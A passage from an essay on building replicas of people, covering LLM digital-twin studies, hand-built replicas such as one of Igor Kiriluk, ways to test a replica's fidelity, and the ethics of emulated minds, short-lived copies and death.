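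Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, came closer to testing the choice between knowledge and character. They divided each of 100 people's records into background and knowledge, ways of making decisions, and preferences. Adding preferences to the other two parts raised accuracy by 1.44 percentage points with one model and 1.22 with another. Adding ways of making decisions to the other two made no significant difference.

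The improvement from the preferences section came almost entirely from questions about whether people would buy products at given prices. That section included what people had said they would pay for other things, so its help with these questions is not surprising. The result does not show that preferences matter more than the rest of a person, because the background section already contained personality scores and values. It fits the argument of *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) that the difficulty lies less in the amount of information than in knowing which earlier answers bear on a new question.

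Demographic facts create the opposite problem, because language models rely on them too much. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10 per cent of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in models' answers. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that demographic profiles brought five of seven models closer to people's values on average, but did so by pulling answers towards the centre of each group. If the builder tells a model Ana's age, sex and politics, the model may become more accurate about women like her but less likely to give answers that differ from theirs.

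Giving a model evidence about the individual doesn't always solve this. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o mini received each participant's associations with some images and then predicted their associations with other images. Its predictions still failed to reproduce the differences between participants. GPT-4o mini is a small and fairly old model, so a current one might do better.

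### Two replicas built by hand

A survey can't test whether a replica sounds like someone or remembers their friends. Turchin and Sitelew tried to build a replica that does both. They gave the model the core facts, the searchable store of ordinary memories, and chat logs from which to learn the person's style. The subject then corrected its factual errors or gave it instructions, such as to be less rude.

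They also recommend telling the replica that it is an ordinary day. In Turchin's experiments, a replica's behavior in an extreme situation reflected the situation more than the person. For example, a replica of Ana that thought it had just returned from the dead might talk mostly about that.

After about a month's work in 2024, Turchin estimated that his own replica got 70 per cent of facts right but captured only 20 per cent of his manner. He rated its ability to produce good new ideas that he might have had as close to zero. These are his own impressions, with no retest to compare them with. They suggest that facts are easier to supply than manner, which the surveys could not have shown.

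*Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes a more ambitious attempt from 2026. Kiriluk was a Russian scientist and transhumanist who died suddenly in 2022. The builder collected about 4,000 pages, including private messages, scientific papers and his mother's recollections, though Kiriluk had never kept a diary. His closest friend said the replica conveyed his style, slang and interests very accurately. But it often forgot things and kept returning to his unfinished PhD.

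It also failed to keep up with events. When people told an early version that one of Kiriluk's articles had come out months earlier, it acknowledged this but later kept saying it should finish the article. The solution was a file of current facts that the system reads first and updates after every conversation.

The replica's manner depended on the language model as well as the records. One version of Claude wrote text that was too tidy, and another "killed Igor's voice". The system now has Claude plan each reply, Gemini write it and Claude edit it. An AI system wrote this part of the account, so it calls for some caution.

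### What ChatGPT chooses to remember

Some records of living people accumulate without anyone intending to build a replica. Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly requested only 4 per cent of the notes ChatGPT stored about them, and that ChatGPT had initiated the rest. Among the notes with psychological content, 73 per cent recorded desires, 16 per cent intentions, 14 per cent emotions and 7 per cent perceptions or experiences. A note could belong to several categories.

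The team regards desires and intentions as fairly lasting, and emotions and perceptions as temporary. On that view, ChatGPT mostly keeps what a builder would want, in line with OpenAI's policy of not storing short-lived details. But the categories are only a rough guide to how long something lasts. A desire for a cheap dinner may pass within hours, and an emotion such as loneliness can last for years.

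Most of ChatGPT's notes closely followed what users had said, but some recorded a passing request as a trait. When one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. If Ana asked the same question while looking for a present for her nephew, a replica built from her notes might keep recommending grunge as if it were her own taste.

### Signs of error and how to test for them

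If Turchin's estimates are right, his replica mostly got the facts right but the manner wrong. A single score would hide this, so facts and manner need separate tests. To check facts, Ana and her husband can write questions about their life together and count how often the replica is right, is wrong or answers that it doesn't know. To check manner, the builder can set aside some emails Ana answered, have the replica answer them too, and ask her friends which reply is hers. This is a small version of Christiano's test with a judge. Both replies should contain the same facts, or her friends may use the facts to recognise hers.

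Marta should answer the emails as well. If Ana's friends can't tell Ana's replies from Marta's, their failure to spot the replica is very weak evidence that it resembles Ana.

A builder can check whether a replica has replaced the person with a stereotype by looking at the questions on which Ana is unusual. Suppose a model given only her age, sex, job and politics predicts 120 of her 200 answers correctly. A replica that has learned nothing more about her will miss nearly all of the other 80, but a good one should get many of them right and still get most of the 120 right. The builder can also score Ana's replica against the answers of Marta, who has a similar profile. If it predicts both women's answers equally well, it represents translators like them, and Ana's letters have added nothing.

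A trivial memory that keeps recurring is easier to detect, because the builder can count how often it comes up. Suppose Ana mentions a holiday in Wales in 2 of 1,000 email replies, and her replica mentions it in 50 replies to the same messages. Somebody has probably stored the holiday with the core facts. Moving it to the store of ordinary memories should reduce the mentions without changing the other answers much. If the other answers get worse, the memory mattered more than it seemed to.

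To limit repetition, Kiriluk's replica blocks a topic for a while after mentioning it. The prompt about his diabetes, for example, can't come up again for 25 messages. This makes conversations less tedious but doesn't correct the weight the replica gives to the topic. Frequent mentions can also be accurate. An unfinished PhD might well have preoccupied the real Kiriluk, and only people who talked to him often could say whether the replica brings it up more than he did.

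The last sign is a passing mood that has become permanent in the replica. The builder can make one replica from letters Ana wrote in a bad month and another from letters she wrote in an ordinary month, then ask both the same questions. If their answers differ more than Ana's own answers do from one month to another, the replicas have copied too much of her temporary state. With only one record, the builder can compare the replica's answers with those Ana gave in the week of her interview and those she gave in the retest two weeks later. If the replica matches the first set much better, it has probably copied something that did not last.

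A longer interval also shows whether a replica is out of date. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) describes building replicas from people's earlier survey answers and scoring them on the same people's later ones. Such a test would penalise a replica whose answers still treated a published article as unfinished. It would also penalise a replica that was faithful when built if the person had since changed, so the builder needs to ask Ana which of her answers differ because she has changed.

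### What behavioural tests cannot show

Most of these tests compare a replica's answers with the person's own. If Ana sincerely says twice in two weeks that she is patient, a replica that says the same gets a perfect score, even if she gets impatient when her train is late. Observing her would help, but only for situations that arise during the observation.

The tests also can't show how a replica arrives at its answers. It might call itself patient because it would wait calmly, or because the word appears in its prompt. Asking it to describe its feelings doesn't help much, since a novelist can write a convincing scene of grief without feeling any. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether Ana would survive as the replica.

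What tests can show about a replica depends partly on when the person's answers are collected. Kiriluk's friends can say whether his replica sounds right, but he can't answer new questions for comparison. Ana can still answer a few hundred questions now and the same ones again in two weeks. If the builder keeps those answers out of her record, her husband will later have something better than his own impression to judge the replica by.

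## When the representation may itself be someone

After years of marriage, Ana's husband has a model of her in his head. He can often predict what she would say, and may almost hear her say it. Few people would call this model a person, but an emulation of her whole brain would have a much better claim to being one. A builder who keeps adding detail to a model might therefore create someone who can suffer, and who loses something when the builder switches the model off.

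### Hofstadter's copy of Carol

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks that even a model in someone's head can contain a little of the person. His wife, Carol, died suddenly of a brain tumour in 1993, when their children were five and two. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he argues that a soul, meaning the inner life each of us calls "I", is a pattern in a brain, and that intimate couples come to run rough copies of each other's patterns. Cass, who reviewed the book for IEEE Spectrum, reports that Hofstadter believes his copy of Carol becomes active when he brings her strongly to mind, such as at an important moment for one of their children.

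*But the soul lives on!* quotes Hofstadter describing such copies as "coarse-grained" and less detailed than the original. He seems to think they keep a person's outlook and manner better than the particulars of a life. In *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following ''I am a Strange Loop''*, Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder (2008) asked him about authors who live on in their books. He answered that ideas alone cannot carry a soul from one brain to another. In his view, Chopin's music does better, although it contains no facts about Chopin's life, and living with someone for years and sharing their deepest goals does better still.

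The copy of Ana in her husband's head would therefore include her sense of humour, her hopes for their old age and the night in the railway station. It would lack her friend's secret, which she has never told him, and most of what it feels like to have her body.

Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder also suggested that such copies might be mere simulations, which we evolved because predicting other people helps us survive. Hofstadter replied that if the pattern exists in fine enough detail, it is the soul itself. He sees the difference between a crude simulation and the real thing as only a matter of degree.

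Even if something of Carol's outlook survived in her husband, it does not follow that anyone other than him experiences it. If Ana's husband enjoys a joke because she taught him to find such jokes funny, the enjoyment is still his. Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind* makes a similar point about loss. Its reviewer says that if consciousness is a pattern, what it runs on should not matter, "and yet it does".

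### Whether imagined characters feel anything

*Mental Models Of People Can Be People* goes further than Hofstadter, arguing that a person's imagination can contain other people with experiences of their own. Its author used to write fiction by deciding on a character's personality, beliefs, emotions and situation, and then waiting to see what the character did. The emotions were more finely graded than words like "happy" or "sad". The sensory detail was sketchy, and it was usually enough to know that a character was eating, unless the food was disgusting. Time passed in jumps, and the author sometimes went back to the start of a scene and changed it.

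The author asks whether any of these differences from ordinary people shows that the characters are not conscious. Blind and deaf people are conscious, and someone who learned about the world only as abstract information fed into the brain presumably would be too. If a computer simulating a human skipped a few hours and inserted the belief that time had passed, the simulated human would still be a person. The author finds no difference that settles the matter and concludes that good novelists probably create and kill people quite often. The author has stopped imagining people in such detail, and admits that this has made it harder to understand others.

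The argument mostly considers the gaps one at a time, but a fictional character has all of them at once. It also relies on a list of what the author noticed while writing, which would leave out any feature of the brain that introspection can't detect, even if experience depends on it. The author's other evidence is that imagined characters can hold long, intelligent conversations. Language-model replicas such as Kiriluk's can hold conversations too, so this evidence would support the existence of many more people than the author had in mind.

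Several readers replied that the imaginer supplies the experience. One said that when they imagine someone happy or angry, they feel it themselves, and their own feelings pause while they do. If two people shared a brain, this reader would expect them to mishear each other, lose interest or resist talking, and would expect the other one to have had new thoughts after a week apart. Imagined characters carry on from where they stopped. The reader compared the imaginer to a robot that can run one mind at a time and carries ten others on drives in its backpack, and was inclined to count one person, not eleven. On this view, a character's suffering can be bad, but it is the imaginer's suffering and we should count it once.

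Another reader saw only two ways to predict how a character in pain will behave. The imaginer can use a rough pattern, as people do when predicting how objects behave, but such a pattern isn't detailed enough to be a person. Or the imaginer can use their own capacity for pain, in which case the pain is the imaginer's.

The author answered that being inside another mind can't by itself stop someone from being a person. If a conscious AI simulated Ana as part of its own thinking, she would still be someone. A human with a vastly improved memory could also work through every molecular step of a simulated person, the way we do mental arithmetic, and feel nothing that the simulated person felt. The reader who proposed the robot accepted that this was possible in principle but doubted that human brains have the capacity.

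Much of the dispute is therefore about what brains can do. The author reports feeling no pain when giving characters pain that changed their behaviour. That would be important evidence if only real pain could change a character's behaviour, but a novelist can work out that a man with a broken leg won't run for a bus. The sceptics have the better case about imagined characters, but it doesn't extend to an emulation on its own computer, which would not have to rely on anybody else's feelings.

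### Which details would make the difference

One comment on the same post distinguishes between fidelity as how closely a simulation resembles the original and fidelity as how detailed the simulation is. If every synapse in an emulation of Ana released too much serotonin, the emulation would be a poor likeness of her but might still be a very unhappy person. A replica might match all her survey answers without feeling anything. A builder therefore can't tell from a replica's accuracy whether it needs protection.

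A model's descriptions of its feelings may not help either. Another reader contrasted a simple statistical model trained on his writing with an emulation that describes its experiences for the same reasons he describes his. The simple model might produce a moving sentence about grief, but only because he had grieved and written about it. A language model trained on Ana's diary is far more complex, but it too would have learned to describe grief from people who felt it. Its descriptions are weak evidence that it feels grief, though they don't show that it feels nothing.

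A working emulation of a human brain without Ana's memories would probably still be somebody, even if it wasn't Ana, so a builder can't rely on leaving them out to avoid creating anyone. Clive Wearing had lost nearly all of his memories and was still delighted to see his wife. Most of Ana's memories distinguish her from other people, while the basic capacity for experience belongs to what Unger calls core psychology, which nearly everyone shares.

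Leaving out her passing state doesn't help much more, since a running emulation will soon have moods of its own. If it runs for ten seconds with toothache, somebody has toothache for ten seconds, regardless of what they remember or what happens afterwards.

It would be safer to leave out the machinery that might produce feelings, or not to run it. The agency can forecast Ana's decisions without simulating a brain, and a scan presumably feels nothing while it is only in storage.

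If a builder needs to run something like a brain, Hofstadter's approach to animals suggests how to act when there is no sharp line. He told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that he refused to eat mammals for about twenty years and gave up all other animals while writing the book. He suspected he might have gone too far, but preferred to err on the side of generosity, as he does when tipping. By the same reasoning, a builder would treat a whole-brain emulation as someone before anybody has proved that it is.

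### Testing without creating people

Yudkowsky worries that an AI might test its method of copying brains by running millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each. If those brains are conscious, the AI may have created millions of people and killed each of them ten seconds later. He calls this kind of wrong "mindcrime". The same worry applies to proposals to consult simulated people, if the AI works out their answers by running the simulations.

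How bad this would be depends on what we count. A million runs of ten seconds add up to about 116 days of experience, so the harm might be small if only the experience matters and most of it is ordinary. But if ending each run is a death, there are a million deaths. The experience also may not be ordinary, because the tests are meant to find faulty simulations, and some faults would make the simulated people ill or terrified.

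This is why he would rather check only small pieces of brain, in the hope that if each piece is faithful, the whole will be too. Even the largest pieces he suggests, two interacting cortical columns, seem very unlikely to be a person, though nobody can prove that they feel nothing.

Small errors can add up across a brain, so comparing thousands of whole simulations with thousands of real brains would be a better test, but Yudkowsky wants to avoid this. A builder could run fewer whole-brain tests by checking the pieces first, and could begin the remaining tests in something like dreamless sleep. But some faults would appear only after the emulation woke up, when it might already be someone who could be harmed.

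### Copies made for a short task

Suppose the builder succeeds, and the emulation of Ana is healthy and goes back to translating. On a busy morning she might copy herself, have the copy translate a contract, and end the copy when the work is done.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) predicts that in a world of cheap brain emulations, which he calls ems, short-lived copies called "spurs" would do most work. An em would make a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur would end or retire before the day was over. Many tasks would take a spur about an hour. Using spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though the em would learn nothing from the work.

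Sometimes a copy is useful because it ends. If Ana's client won't let anyone keep knowledge of a confidential contract, a spur could read it, report only whether the translation is acceptable, and end. Hanson similarly imagines sealed "safes" in which copies of two ems discuss a secret and send out a single bit, such as whether one has convinced the other.

Hanson expects ems to see a spur's end as a part of their life they choose not to remember, rather than as death. He has compared it to going to a party after taking a drug that will erase the evening from memory. Most people wouldn't think the partygoer dies when the evening ends. Parfit's sleeping pill case seems to support the same conclusion.

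But the person who wakes up after the party still has the brain that was there, along with any bruises and habits picked up that evening, while a spur leaves only its finished work. When she is copied, Ana can say that she will forget the next hour, but she will also have an hour that she remembers. The spur's hour happens at the same time, and it is odd to say she has forgotten it.

Responsibility raises a similar problem. If Ana breaks a window at the party, she broke it even though she can't remember doing so. It is less clear that she is to blame if her spur commits fraud. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel discusses Shriya-2, whom someone restores from a backup made in March after the previous Shriya committed crimes in July. Shriya-2 could argue that nobody would blame her for those crimes if she had been running alongside the other Shriya since March, and that the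 only difference is that she started later. In Hanson's world, the copies of one person form a clan that shares liability. That settles who is liable, but it doesn't make the copies one person, since families could share liability too.

Hanson is also mainly predicting what ems would believe. Employers would prefer workers who don't mind ending, so ems with that attitude would make more copies of themselves and become common. This could happen even if the attitude were mistaken. Bees die defending their hives, and we don't infer from this that a bee's death is only a loss of memory.

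### Whose future the copy loses

One could say instead that each copy is an individual from the moment it starts to run. Hanson himself says copies start with the same memories and then have different experiences. At noon, Ana's spur could go on to learn Dutch or write a book, but if someone ends it, it will do neither, whatever the other Ana does.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan's account of why death is bad helps to show what is at stake. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) he argues that the badness of a death for its victim depends on how good the lost future would have been and on how closely the victim is tied to it. These ties include memories, intentions and other psychological connections. One simple way to express the idea is

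$$B = \sum_t c_t v_t$$

where $v_t$ is how good year $t$ of the lost future would have been and $c_t$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the ties between the victim now and the person who would have lived that year.

Suppose Ana's spur would lose 30 years by dying, each worth 1, and its ties to those years average 0.6. The badness of its death is 30 × 0.6, or 18. An emulation with no memories or plans might lose 60 equally good years, but if its ties to them average 0.1, the badness is 6. These numbers are invented, but McMahan uses the same reasoning to explain why he thinks death is worse for a young adult than for a newborn, even though the newborn loses more years. Leaving out Ana's past could therefore make it less bad to end an emulation, but it would not make the emulation's pain less bad.

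The spur has existed for only an hour, but it has Ana's plans, skills and love for her husband, so it is closely tied to its own future. On McMahan's account, its short past doesn't make its death trivial. He also thinks rational concern for one's own future depends on the continued existence of the parts of the brain that make consciousness possible. This suggests that another Ana on another computer would not give the spur a future, though he wrote about living brains, and applying his view to a computer would require deciding what counts as the same brain there.

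Parfit would count the other Ana's future as almost as good as the spur's own. The spur is in much the same position as the traveller in his Branch-Line Case, who will die within days while his Replica lives on. The spur loses roughly an hour's thoughts if Parfit is right, but 30 years if only its own continuation counts. The two sides could agree on the formula and on everything that happens to both copies, and still disagree about which years the formula should count.

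Schwitzgebel asks whether it matters, when someone kills Shriya-2, if her last backup was ten days or ten years old. On Parfit's view it matters a great deal, because the loss grows as the copies diverge. A recent backup preserves nearly all of her, but an old one may have little in common with her. Someone who thinks each copy has its own future would say that Shriya-2 loses hers in both cases, even if the killing is worse when the backup is older.

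Hanson's defenders could add that a spur that enjoys its hour is no worse off than if nobody had made it. One reader of *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* argued similarly that a being with a nice life and a painless, unexpected end is probably not worse than no being. Its author replied that death is bad in itself, even if nobody notices. The reader's comparison may justify making the spur, but at noon the choice is between ending it and letting it continue. Similarly, parents can't defend killing a child by saying the child would otherwise never have existed.

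Consent is a better defence. Ana agreed to the arrangement at eleven, and the spur remembers agreeing. It might still change its mind, perhaps because it has become absorbed in a difficult clause and wants to see how the book turns out. Hanson thinks retirement at a slow speed would be very cheap, since the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. At a thousandth of full speed, a calendar year would cost about as much as nine hours at full speed, though the spur would experience only about nine hours. The client could also save the spur's final state instead of deleting it, but if nobody ever runs it again, the spur will have lost the same future as if it had been deleted.
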